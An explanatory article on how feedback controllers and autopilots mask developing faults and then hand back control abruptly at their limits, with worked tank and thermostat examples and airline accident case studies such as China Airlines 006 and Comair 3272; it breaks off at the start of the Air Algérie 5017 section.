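# Recovery from automation failures at the edge of the operating envelope

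## Automatic control, its limits and the person who watches it

Recovery from an automation failure means regaining control of a system after the automation running it reaches the limit of what it can correct. Automation here means any system that carries out a control task without moment-to-moment human action, such as the autopilot that holds an airliner's altitude, the cruise control that holds a car's speed, or the controllers that keep a chemical plant at the right temperature. The person responsible for the automation, called the operator, may be a pilot, a driver or an engineer in a control room, and has little to do most of the time.

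Feedback control is older than electronics. James Watt's centrifugal governor of 1788 used a feedback loop, as modern flight computers do, to hold a steam engine at a roughly constant speed with nobody at the valve. By 1868, England had more than 75,000 governors at work, according to *ECE 486 Control Systems*, a University of Illinois lecture course. The Sperry Corporation developed the first autopilot, which also used feedback, in 1912.

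### The feedback loop

Someone sets a room's thermostat to a target of 20°C. The thermostat controls an electric heater whose output can vary. A thermometer, the sensor, measures the room's temperature. The controller, a small circuit in the thermostat, subtracts the measurement from the target and sets the heater's output according to the difference, called the error. The heater is the actuator, the part that carries out the controller's commands. As the room warms, the error shrinks and the controller turns the heater down. The control loop is closed as long as the measurement keeps influencing the heater's output.

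An open door or a frosty night will push the temperature away from the target. Engineers call anything that does this a disturbance. The controller needs no information about the cause because it responds only to the error.

The simplest rule makes the heat proportional to the error. That has an awkward consequence: no error, no heat, so on a cold day the room has to settle somewhat below 20°C to keep the heater on at all. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, a textbook for engineers and scientists, work through an example of the same problem. Raising the gain (the strength of the controller's response) from 1 to 5 cuts the lasting error from a half of the requested change to about a sixth. It also makes the system swing back and forth more, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable. The usual remedy is a second term that adds up the error over time:

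u(t) = k_p · e(t) + k_i · ∫ e(t) dt

Here u is the command to the actuator, e is the error, and k_p and k_i are fixed gains. As long as some error remains, the sum keeps changing and so does the command. The command can stop changing only when the error is zero, so if the system settles, it settles exactly on target. Engineers often add a third term for the error's rate of change, and the family is called PID control (proportional, integral, derivative). A 2002 survey that Åström and Murray quote covered more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, and 97% were of this type.

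### Three kinds of limit

The controller is guaranteed to settle on target only while the actuator has spare capacity. Suppose the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and the heater can deliver at most 2,000 watts. Holding the room at 20°C takes 1,000 watts when it is 10°C outside and all 2,000 when it is 0°C. The thermometer reads 20°C in both cases. At −5°C, holding 20°C would take 2,500 watts, so the room cools to 15°C.

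Below freezing, the heater is already at its maximum, a condition called saturation, so the controller can correct no further. O'Reilly's *Implementation Issues* explains that the calculated command can still grow without bound, even though the equipment lacks the power to follow it. Åström and Murray describe this as a broken feedback loop, because the actuator (here, the heater) stays at its limit whatever the sensor measures.

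Their example is a car on cruise control that meets a six-degree hill five seconds into a simulation. The throttle opens fully, but the car still slows down. The engine has slightly more torque than the slope requires, so the car slowly returns to its set speed, at about 25 seconds. By then the error sum has grown so large that the throttle stays wide open, and the car overshoots and settles only at about 40 seconds. Engineers call this windup. A correction to the controller removes the overshoot but cannot add power to the engine. The example also shows that saturation need not mean the loss of the system. This car recovered because it had a little torque to spare, but on a steeper hill it would have kept slowing.

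The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which the automation can keep the system under control. For the heated room, the envelope ends at 0°C outdoors if nothing else affects the temperature. That is a physical limit, and physical limits apply to speed of movement as well as to range. Another lecture, the University of Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup*, gives the example of a car's front wheels, which turn no more than 30 degrees either way, and adds that many actuators also have a maximum speed.

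An envelope can end while the system still has plenty of power, because the designers did not foresee the conditions. If a lamp is placed next to a thermostat's thermometer, the thermometer may read 20°C while the room is at 14°C. The heater could supply the missing warmth, but the thermostat's designers assumed that the reading represents the room. In driving, the foreseen conditions are formally called the operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains as the "when and where" of a feature's design. For example, a designer might limit a feature to motorways in dry weather. A wet mountain road is then outside the feature's domain, even though the car's brakes and steering still have their full range.

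The envelope also depends on how much authority the designers give the controller. A landlord worried about old wiring might cap the heater at 1,200 watts, and the envelope would then end at 8°C outdoors instead of 0°C. Engineers set such limits deliberately, often for good reasons. They may let a lane-keeping system apply only a gentle force to the steering wheel, so that the driver can always overpower it, although the motor could push much harder.

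The three limits can look alike from the outside, since the room is cold in each case, but they leave the person who takes over with different prospects. If the limit is physical, taking over adds no capacity because the heater is already saturated, so the operator has to change something else, by closing a window or accepting a lower temperature. If the limit is on the automation's authority, the operator may have a reserve that the automation was never allowed to use. If the designers did not foresee the conditions, the operator can add judgement, provided he or she understands what is happening.

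### From controlling to supervising

In supervisory control, the operator of an automated system sets goals and monitors while the machine acts. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the record of a US National Research Council workshop, traces the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes the loop by itself and acts on new information with only "blanket authorization" from the supervisor. In a looser sense, it only processes data for display, or translates an order into detailed commands, without acting on the results. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, because everything he or she sees and does passes through the computer.

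They describe the work as a five-step cycle in which the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it while making small adjustments, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience for the next plan. Their simplest case is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. A later list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds a separate step, diagnosing the problem, between monitoring and intervening. The lift attendant hardly needs this step because he has seen the passenger, but an operator badly needs it when the automation has been compensating for an unknown fault.

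The experts at the workshop reported a common belief that favors keeping the supervisor, namely that for most complex processes people were far better than any computer at handling non-routine circumstances. Part of the reason was that nobody could write down the equations and criteria for those circumstances. The comparison is four decades old, and computers have since taken over much of the work it reserved for people. The reason has held up better, because designers cannot program a response to a situation they have not thought of.

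An operator is out of the loop when they watch an automated task without controlling it, and so lack the knowledge that controlling it would give. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces the phrase to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control and reports no agreed definition, even among the specialists who had gathered to write one. It proposes three grades for driving: a driver who steers and monitors is in the loop, one who monitors without steering is "on the loop", and one who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. This distinction is useful for judging a driver's attention. For the study of failures, the wider meaning, which also counts the attentive watcher as out of the loop, has some support. Merat and colleagues cite experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which pilots outside the manual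 control loop were slower to detect changes in how the system responded.

The handback is the moment the automation gives up control, with or without warning, and the takeover is the moment the operator resumes it. The takeover can come before or after the handback. A driver who sees a hill coming can take over by pressing the accelerator before the cruise control runs out of throttle. If an autopilot disconnects and the pilot takes three seconds to realize it, nobody is flying the aircraft during that time.

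Regulators now write these roles into law. The UN rules on driver control assistance, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, cover systems that steer and adjust speed while the driver supervises and does the rest. Only an automated driving system, which by definition manages every situation reasonably expected in its design domain, may permit the driver to disengage. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for such systems, and UN News (2026) reported that they must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. These systems can still depend on a "fallback user", an occupant who must be ready to drive if the system requests it. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a response from the international federation of motoring clubs, calls for clear and uniform rules on that role.

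### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what is wrong with this division of labour. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge criticises designers who regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and therefore try to eliminate the operator from the system. One irony is that designers make mistakes too, and these are a major source of operating trouble. The other, which has had the more lasting influence, is that a designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves that person "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, not chosen because people are good at them, and the designer may have provided little support for them.

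In Bainbridge's account, the operator is left with monitoring the automation and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong. Monitoring is difficult because the company installed the automatic controller to do the job better than the operator, and now expects the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If a computer decides faster than a person, on more variables and by more exact criteria, no person can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Taking over is difficult because something has probably already gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice lately. Bainbridge summarized the argument as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in control could do.

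She argued from the structure of the job and offered few figures. She noted that the people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it. She did not conclude that engineers should automate less. Where a process is simple and cheap to shut down, she recommended shutting it down automatically, which takes the operator out of the emergency. Her argument applies most strongly to systems that cannot just stop, such as an aircraft in flight. For these, she suspected that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training.

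Later writers have widened the argument. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), *The ironies of human factors* (2025)

 applies it to the human-factors profession itself, which tends to treat the variability of human performance as a liability to be controlled. The paper's reply is that few of the profession's usual remedies, automation among them, would ever work without people who adapt.

Whether Bainbridge's operator can rescue a failing system depends on how the fault stays hidden while the automation compensates for it, how an operator who has only been watching responds when control returns, and whether the recovery comes in time. Bainbridge remarked in passing that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects. She also noted that some failures leave several minutes for thought and others only a few seconds.

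## How automatic correction hides a developing fault

Bainbridge's point that automatic control can camouflage a fault applies to every feedback loop. The controller cancels the early trend that would warn an operator, so the trend never appears on the gauge. In Bainbridge's words, trends "do not become apparent until they are beyond control".

Masking means hiding a developing fault by correcting its effects, so that the variable people watch stays normal. As the fault grows, the controller has to do more to hold the target, and the change shows in quantities few people watch, such as the heater's power, the valve's opening or the angle of a control surface. In the heated room, the thermometer reads 20°C whether the window is shut or slightly open, and only the electricity meter shows the difference.

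### A leaking tank

In an invented example, a pump draws 40 litres a minute from a tank, and an inlet valve lets in the same amount, so the level stays constant. The valve can supply up to 100 litres a minute. At minute 0 a leak opens, and it grows by 1 litre a minute every minute. An alarm sounds when the tank is 200 litres short, and the pump runs dry and fails when it is 800 litres short.

Suppose first that the valve stays at 40. After t minutes the leak is t litres a minute and the tank has lost t²/2 litres, which is 200 litres at minute 20 and 800 at minute 40.

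Now put an ideal controller on the valve, one that responds instantly and leaves no error. To hold the level it has to supply the normal demand plus the leak:

inflow = 40 + t

The level stays constant for the first hour. The valve is fully open at minute 60, and by any later minute t the tank has lost (t − 60)²/2 litres. The alarm sounds at minute 80 and the pump fails at minute 100.

| | Valve left fixed | Automatic valve |
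|---|---|---|
| Level starts to fall | minute 0 | minute 60 |
| Alarm (200 litres lost) | minute 20 | minute 80 |
| Leak at the alarm | 20 litres a minute | 80 litres a minute |
| Unused valve capacity at the alarm | 60 litres a minute | none |
| Pump fails (800 litres lost) | minute 40 | minute 100 |

If nobody acts, the alarm comes 20 minutes before the failure in both cases, but an operator who does act is much better off with the fixed valve. He can open it fully at minute 20, which refills the tank in five or six minutes, and then hold the level until minute 60. The pump would then fail at minute 100, so he has 80 minutes to find the hole. An operator with the automatic valve has 20 minutes, a leak four times as large and a valve that is already wide open. By the time her alarm sounds, 3,200 litres have leaked out, although the tank is only 200 litres short.

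The controller did no harm in itself. With nobody in the room, it postponed the pump's failure by an hour. The trouble is that nobody knew the hour was running out, even though the valve's opening rose in exact step with the leak. Anyone who had looked at the valve at minute 20 and seen 60 instead of 40 would also have had 80 minutes. (A real controller is a little less perfect. The two-term rule from the previous section, faced with a steadily growing leak, lets the level settle slightly low and stay there, which hardly looks like an emergency.)

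Something similar happened on Air Transat Flight 236 from Toronto to Lisbon on 24 August 2001. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the flight in *Airbus A330-243*. A fuel line in the right engine cracked and began to leak at 04:38. An automatic system pumped spare fuel from the tail into the wings, sending extra to the leaking side to keep them balanced. The tail tank was empty at 05:30. At 05:33, 55 minutes after the leak began, a message warned the crew of a fuel imbalance between the wings. The US pilots' association AOPA adds that the last transfer usually comes much later in a flight, but the crew were busy with odd oil readings and did not find it unusual. Both engines eventually ran out of fuel, and the pilots glided to a landing in the Azores.

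The masking there was only partial, because pumping fuel between tanks could not disguise the fall in the total on board. But the airline's procedures required a fuel check only every ten degrees of longitude, and at the last check before the message, about twenty minutes into the leak, the total was within 1% of the plan. The transfers hid the imbalance, which was the symptom that triggers an automatic message.

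### Why better control hides more

Feedback hides faults by doing what engineers want it to do. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) says its main benefits include weakening the effect of outside disturbances and making the system less sensitive to changes in the equipment. A leak is a disturbance, and a worn pump is a change in the equipment, so the loop hides both.

*Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) explains that faults are harder to detect in a closed loop because feedback weakens their effects. In its helicopter experiment, the detection software used both the controller's commands and the sensors' measurements to identify three faults that occurred one after another. Similarly, the tank's level alone reveals nothing for an hour, but the level and the valve together reveal the leak from the start.

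*Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) gives a simulated example in which data from normal operation were not enough to reliably diagnose a feedback-controlled system. The diagnosis succeeded, after 400 time steps, only when the procedure added a small test signal, with its energy capped to disturb the system as little as possible.

Some of the clearest physical evidence comes from drones. For *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues flew a four-rotor drone 247 times, with either undamaged propellers or 10% or 15% damage to a blade. With 10% damage, the drone followed almost the same path as an undamaged one. At 15% it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and near 30% it did so consistently.

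The team then looked at the rotor speeds, which reflect the controller's effort, and measured how closely each reading resembled the one before it. When a system recovers slowly from small disturbances, successive readings are more alike, so this measure should rise as stability declines, and it did. A value from a flight with 15% damage was higher than one from an undamaged flight 76% of the time. With 10% damage the figure was 59%, where chance would give 50%. The evidence of damage had therefore moved into the controller's effort, as the tank example predicts, but it was weak at 10% damage, when a warning would be most useful.

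Van Beers and colleagues also tried a more robust controller, which could still maintain a hover with 55% of a blade tip missing. They remark that improving a controller in this way only moves the instability to a higher level of damage. The improvement also lengthens the period in which an observer sees nothing wrong.

Lost capacity may not matter until it is needed. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) simulates an electronic power converter that loses part of its capacity in two steps. After the first loss, at 100 seconds, a fault-tolerant controller still tracked its targets acceptably. After the second, at 150 seconds, the voltage settled at a lower level. When the load changed at 200 seconds, the converter had too little capacity left to respond, and the voltage fell below 90% of its nominal value.

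Doctors have the same worry about newborn babies in intensive care. Some hospitals use machines that adjust the oxygen a baby breathes to keep its blood oxygen within a target range. *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* describes how an infection such as sepsis can lower the baby's blood oxygen while the monitor still shows a normal value, because the machine supplies more oxygen to compensate. The paper's unit therefore alerts its medical staff when the oxygen supplied trends upward by more than 5%. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* cites a pooled analysis of 13 trials, with 343 patients, in which the machines kept babies in the target range better than staff did by hand. It also reports that no study had yet been designed to measure clinical outcomes, so we don't know how often masking delays treatment.

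### Failures that resemble masking

People describe several other failures in the same words ("the instruments looked fine"), and the remedies differ.

When an alarm fails, the variable has left its normal range but the alarm stays silent, and a glance at the gauge would reveal the problem. Under masking, the level really is normal, so the gauge and alarm are both working correctly and a second alarm on the level would add nothing. Bainbridge treats the two problems separately. For alarm failure, she asks who will notice that the alarm system has stopped working, and suggests "alarms on alarms" where necessary. Air Transat 236 had a small warning-system problem as well as masking. The imbalance message should have brought up the fuel display automatically, but the crew had manually selected the engine display, which blocked the fuel display for about a minute.

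Under masking the sensor reading is true, whereas a false reading makes an abnormal variable look normal, as the lamp beside the thermostat did. The two problems tend to leave different traces. *OperAItor* (2026) found that in a simulated chemical plant, a failed pump showed up partly in the output of a temperature controller, which was working harder to compensate, while a biased pressure sensor showed up mostly in its own measurement. These traces don't always identify the fault, however. The diagnostic methods in *OperAItor* had a true fault among their top three guesses in all 20 test scenarios, but their first guess was sometimes wrong, mostly when faults had similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a biased pressure sensor. Masking and false readings can also occur together. On Air Algérie Flight 5017 in 2014, the autopilot held the altitude while false engine readings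 caused the aircraft to lose speed.

An abrupt breakdown exceeds the controller's capacity at once, so no period of successful correction hides it. On 4 November 2025, the left engine and its pylon separated from the wing of an MD-11 freighter just after the nose lifted for take-off at Louisville. According to *Accident and Serious Incident Reports*, the aircraft failed to gain height and crashed about 1,000 metres beyond the airport. Bainbridge notes that "catastrophic" breaks are relatively easy to identify. For the same reason, she rejects the idea that computers should copy the gradual way in which people's performance gets worse, and writes that automatic systems "should fail obviously". An obvious failure can still be fatal, as it was at Louisville, so her advice is best read as being about making faults noticeable. A controller can keep correcting while it signals that something is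 unusual, and she recommends that the automation monitor for unusual movements of variables.

### China Airlines Flight 006

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) documents a case of masking almost second by second. On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. Nearly ten hours into the flight, it was at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco, with the autopilot engaged. The autopilot controlled roll with the ailerons and spoilers, which are movable panels on the wings. It was not connected to the rudder, the panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right. A separate system managed speed by moving the throttles.

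Just after 10:10 Pacific time the aircraft ran into light turbulence. Its speed rose, and the speed system throttled back all four engines. At 10:11:10 the system moved the throttles forward again. Three engines responded, but number 4, the outermost on the right wing, stayed at low power. Investigators later found about a tenth of a millimetre of wear in its fuel control, which left the engine short of fuel for accelerating. They concluded that the engine had probably also been supplying most of the cabin's air. The same engine had lost thrust on two other flights that week.

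With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to swing and roll to the right. A pilot would correct this mainly with the rudder. The autopilot could correct it only by rolling the aircraft to the left, turning the pilots' control wheels as it did so. At 10:12:42 the engine stopped burning fuel altogether, and the autopilot's correction grew quickly.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank | Airspeed (knots) |
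|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | centred | almost level | 255 |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | 250 |
| 10:13:05 | about 20° left | 3° left | 243 |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left | falling |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level | falling |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right | 225 |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right | 221 |

For more than two and a half minutes the wings stayed within about three degrees of level. Until about 10:14:00 the heading changed by only about 4 degrees, which the NTSB calls almost imperceptible. Only the airspeed looked wrong, and it held the captain's attention. The correction was making the airspeed problem worse, because holding the aircraft straight with roll alone makes it fly slightly sideways and adds drag.

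The crew were busy. The flight engineer tried to restart the engine, although the maximum altitude for a restart was 30,000 feet. The first officer asked air traffic control for a lower altitude. At about 10:14:30 the captain used an autopilot control to lower the nose. The speed still fell, so at 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster by hand. That was 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine failed to accelerate. By then the aircraft was banked at 64 degrees and its heading had swung by 57 degrees, with nearly all of that swing in the last minute.

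The aircraft rolled onto its back, pitched almost 70 degrees nose-down and dropped into cloud, losing more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The pilots saw their attitude indicators, which show bank and pitch, spin to positions they could not believe, and decided that the instruments had failed. The flight engineer thought the other three engines had stopped. The NTSB found no sign of either failure and concluded that the pilots had become disoriented. Forces of up to five times gravity pinned the engineer against the console. The aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, and the captain saw the horizon. He levelled off at about 9,500 feet, less than two and a half minutes after disconnecting the autopilot. He landed at San Francisco with large parts of the tailplane missing and the wings permanently bent upward. Two people were seriously injured.

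The autopilot had reached the limit of its authority while most of the aircraft's own control reserve was unused. Boeing's training manual states that the rudder can balance the loss of an outer engine even with the other three at maximum continuous thrust. During the fall, the flight recorder registered control wheel angles of 57 and 59 degrees, more than twice what the autopilot could command.

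### The captain or the machine

The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. Its case is strong. Under Boeing's procedure for an engine failure with the autopilot on, pilots were to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, then disconnect the autopilot and finish the correction by hand. The captain had handled engine failures on 11 simulator training flights, but he used no rudder on the accident flight. He also did not notice the bank until he disconnected the autopilot, although the attitude indicator was right beside the airspeed indicator he was watching. The NTSB considered fatigue, since it was past two in the morning in Taipei, but found that his performance did not support that explanation.

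Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, used the same accident in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) to argue that the fault lay in the design and that people were wrong to blame automation as such. He thought the machines did their work well but gave the crew too little feedback about it, so the crew were unprepared when the machines reached their limits. He asked the reader to imagine a captain who hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. As the correction grew, the first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

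Norman's other evidence is a pilot's report from 1987. On a three-engined airliner at 35,000 feet, the flight engineer noticed that a fuel tank was emptying when it should not have been. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. The captain noticed only then that the control wheel was turned to the right, and he had the autopilot switched off as a test. The aircraft began to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, the aircraft was 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been correcting for the imbalance without the crew noticing. Norman later took part in an informal re-run in a NASA simulator, where the crew member playing the flight engineer failed to notice the turned wheel even though he had read the report beforehand. One informal trial proves little, but it counts against the idea that a more careful crew would have seen the wheel.

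The flight recorder data support each reading for a different part of the flight. Until 10:13:43 the wheel was the only direct sign in the cockpit of the approaching loss of control. The NTSB itself accepts that the wheel was outside the captain's regular instrument scan, and writes that the autopilot "effectively masked" the problem. Norman's explanation is better for those two and a half minutes. After 10:14:00 the problem was no longer masked. The growing bank was plainly displayed for most of a minute, and the first officer saw it and spoke up at about the time the autopilot disengaged. Better feedback about how much the autopilot was correcting might have got the captain's attention sooner, but in that last minute he was looking at something else while the bank was on display.

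Norman also wrongly describes the crew as unaware of the developing problem. They knew that an engine had failed, because the flight engineer had told them, but they did not know how much of the autopilot's control the failure had used up. So masking can hide the size of a problem from people who know its cause.

Human colleagues do not always speak up either, as another of Norman's cases shows. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer did not realize this because the captain rarely answered anyway. In an airline's simulator study of the same problem, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman argues fairly that silence is dangerous whether it comes from a person or a machine, but the talkative first officer in his thought experiment seems somewhat idealized in light of this evidence.

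A third explanation, from a University of Bielefeld summary, is that the aircraft was too high to keep its speed on three engines and had to descend at once. The NTSB's figures partly support this. The best cruising altitude on three engines was 37,000 feet, so even a perfect warning would not have let the crew stay at the altitude they were flying. But when the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft was still flying at 221 knots, well above its stalling speed of about 155, and the uncorrected roll caused the loss of control.

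Norman's most general claim is that automation had reached an awkward "intermediate level of intelligence". It was powerful enough to take over people's work, but not to handle every abnormality or give the running commentary a colleague would. He concluded that designers should make it either less or more intelligent. The NTSB comes close to agreeing with the first option when it says that a captain flying by hand would probably have been more alert to the growing forces. The second option is less clear because it combines the ability to correct with the ability to report, and only better reporting reduces masking. The tank's controller has no intelligence, yet it masks the leak perfectly. The hardier drone controller corrected better, so it could hide more damage.

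Reporting can be simple when the designer knows what to look for, such as a valve at 60 that normally sits at 40. Norman conceded this, and said that any competent programmer could write such a check for a control wheel. He thought the hard part was the next fault, in another system, that nobody had thought to check for. Designers also had little reason to try, because the automation works just as well without reporting anything. The drone method partly addresses unforeseen faults, since it needs no model of the fault, but it gives neither the cause nor the distance to the limit. Displays of remaining control reserve are meant to fill that gap. About fifteen years after *Problem of Automation* (1990) came out, Norman wrote in a note on his website that it was still relevant, especially with automation moving into cars.

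Aviation has since adopted part of his advice. *SE032*, a set of design goals for autopilots, includes alerting the crew if the aircraft's response differs significantly from what the autopilot has been commanded to do. On Flight 006 that alert would have come late, because the autopilot masked the engine failure and kept the aircraft's response almost exactly as commanded until the wheel reached its limit. An alert based on the wheel's angle could have come more than a minute earlier.

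Monitors of this sort also depend on their own sensors. On 9 January 2021 a Boeing 737 of the Indonesian airline Sriwijaya Air crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta. AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* explains that friction in the mechanism prevented the automatic throttle from reducing power on the right engine, so it kept reducing power on the left. The aircraft turned left while the autopilot was commanding a roll to the right. A monitor was meant to switch off the automatic throttle in this situation, but it acted late because the spoiler angle it received was too low, according to the investigators' findings in AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021*. The investigators also listed complacency about automation among the factors, and noted that the control wheel was turned to the right as the aircraft rolled left.

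## What happens when the automation reaches its limit

As long as a controller compensates for a growing disturbance, the variable people watch stays normal. Once the controller reaches its limit, that variable can collapse within seconds. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how complex systems fail, calls this decompensation. Doctors use the same word when a weakened heart can no longer compensate by beating faster.

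### Decompensation

Decompensation has two phases. In the first, the automatic response grows with the disturbance and cancels it. In the second, the response cannot grow any further, the disturbance continues, and performance collapses. Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, describe a system that exhausts its capacity to adapt while its problems cascade. For the leaking tank, the first phase lasts from minute 0 to minute 60, and the second ends when the pump fails at minute 100.

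Saturation alone does not cause a collapse. The heated room, for example, settled at a lower temperature. The tank does worse because the leak keeps growing after the valve is fully open.

In aircraft, the correction can also use up something the aircraft needs. On China Airlines 006, the autopilot's corrections to hold the wings level added drag and slowed the aircraft. The aircraft's response to the controls can also reverse. A wing produces more lift as its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, increases, but only up to a critical value. Beyond that, the smooth flow over the wing breaks down and lift falls, which is a stall. When an autopilot raises the nose to hold altitude, lift therefore increases before the stall but decreases after it.

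Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls a system brittle if its performance falls rapidly once events push it past its limits. He thinks systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realize. He applies "saturation" more widely than control engineers do, to any unit that has run out of ways to respond to current demands, such as a crowded intensive care ward. He wants people to track the capacity for manoeuvre, meaning the control reserve left before saturation, compared with what present and coming demands will require. By this measure the tank is in trouble at minute 50, even though its level is perfect, because the valve has 10 litres a minute in reserve and the leak will use that up in ten minutes.

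Much of the evidence for the theory comes from case studies of people coping under pressure in hospitals, fire services and armies. These studies support decompensation as a recurring pattern, but they don't show when a particular system will collapse, which depends on quantities such as the valve's capacity and how fast the leak grows.

### Bumpy transfers

Control engineers call a switch from automatic to manual control a bumpless transfer if it leaves the actuator's output unchanged. Suppose the thermostat is running the heater at 1,900 watts and someone switches to a manual dial set at 1,000. The heat immediately drops by almost half. A bumpless design would set the dial to 1,900 before the switch.

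A transfer to manual control at the edge of the envelope is usually bumpy. It comes late because the controller's corrections mask the need for it until the reserve is gone. It is large because the operator must supply all at once a correction that the controller built up gradually. The controls are also far from neutral, so their position matters a great deal when the automation disengages.

The tank shows how much. Suppose the controller gives up at minute 60, with the valve fully open. If the valve stays open, the pump fails 40 minutes later. If the valve springs back to its normal setting of 40 litres a minute, the entire leak is suddenly uncorrected, and after s minutes the tank has lost

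60s + s²/2 litres

This reaches the fatal 800 litres after about 12 minutes. Losing the correction has cost the operator 28 of the 40 minutes.

With some aircraft controls, the airflow pushes a deflected surface towards a different position as soon as nothing holds it. Trim, a setting that relieves the pilot of holding a constant force on the controls, instead stays where the autopilot left it. A pilot who takes over an aircraft trimmed strongly nose-up may have to push hard just to stop the nose rising. Even a bumpless transfer would leave the operator with an unusual control position and no explanation for it.

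The Flight Safety Foundation reports that an expert panel gave its highest priority to 12 issues in pilot training. One was the difficulty of understanding the situation and regaining control when automation reaches its limit and disconnects. The ranking reflects the panel's judgement of risk rather than a count of accidents, but the accidents described below illustrate the panel's concern.

### The autopilot disengages: Comair 3272

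On 9 January 1997 an Embraer EMB-120, a twin-propeller airliner with 29 people on board, was descending through cloud towards Detroit. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) attributes the loss of control to a thin, rough layer of ice on the surfaces that provide lift. Such ice adds drag and makes a wing stall at a higher speed than usual. The ice probably built up between 7,000 and 4,000 feet, and the pilots may have been unable to see it, according to the investigators' findings reproduced in the FAA's *Comair Findings*.

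They also had little chance to feel it, because the autopilot was flying the descents, turns and speed reductions. The air traffic controller had asked for 190 knots, then 170, then 150, so the crew expected the airspeed to fall. The wing flaps, which let an aircraft fly more slowly, were retracted.

At 15:54:05 the aircraft began a left turn that the controller had requested. Five seconds later it was banked at about 23 degrees, and the control wheel began to move right as the autopilot acted to stop the roll, but the bank kept steepening. For the first few seconds the roll would have looked much like the turn the crew had ordered.

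The crew's recorded remarks were about speed. At 15:54:20.8 the captain pointed out the low-speed indicator, and about three seconds later he said "power". Engine power was already rising from idle, but the right engine was producing more torque than the left, which would tend to swing the nose further left. At 15:54:24, as the first officer was saying "thanks", the bank passed 45 degrees, the stall warning began and the autopilot disconnected. The airspeed was 146 knots, only 4 below what the controller had asked for.

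In the next two seconds the control wheel moved from 18 degrees right to 19 degrees left. The bank increased from 45 degrees to about 140, most of the way upside down, and the nose dropped from 2 degrees above the horizon to 17 below. The cockpit recording ends 16 seconds after the disconnection, and nobody survived.

The bump was the wheel's movement when the autopilot disengaged. The autopilot had been holding the wheel to the right against the roll, but within two seconds the wheel was to the left, adding to the roll. Most likely, the autopilot's motor had been holding the wheel against a load that nobody took up when the motor let go. The pilots had only seconds to notice the bank, understand it and apply a large opposite correction.

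The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the autopilot. The Board blamed the FAA for failing to set adequate certification standards for flight in ice, get US airlines to adopt an approved de-icing procedure, and require adequate minimum speeds. The contributing factors it listed were the crew's decision to fly near the lower speed limit with the flaps up and the airline's failure to give its pilots clear minimum speeds. *Fatal crash shines light on in-flight icing danger* (2009), from the trade publication Aviation International News, found the omission of the autopilot unexplained, although the body of the report covers it in detail.

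The Board's choice can be defended because ice and low speed, rather than the autopilot, brought the wing close to a stall, and would have done so with a crew flying by hand at the same speed. But that crew would also have been holding the wheel to the right against the aircraft's tendency to roll left. The autopilot took away that sign of the danger, which was one of the few available.

Another EMB-120 nearly crashed in a similar way in 2001. In its submission to that investigation, the Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, argued that the autopilot and trim had left the crew with an "excessively challenging situation" when the autopilot disengaged. A union has an interest in placing the fault outside the cockpit, but its description closely matches the bumpy transfer of control on Comair 3272.

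### The autopilot carries on: Air Algérie 5017

On 24 July 2014 a McDonnell Douglas MD-83 operated for Air Algérie left Ouagadougou for Algiers with 116 people on board. It levelled off at 31,000 feet at 01:37, near a line of storms. The autopilot held the altitude and heading, and the autothrottle held the speed by adjusting engine thrust.

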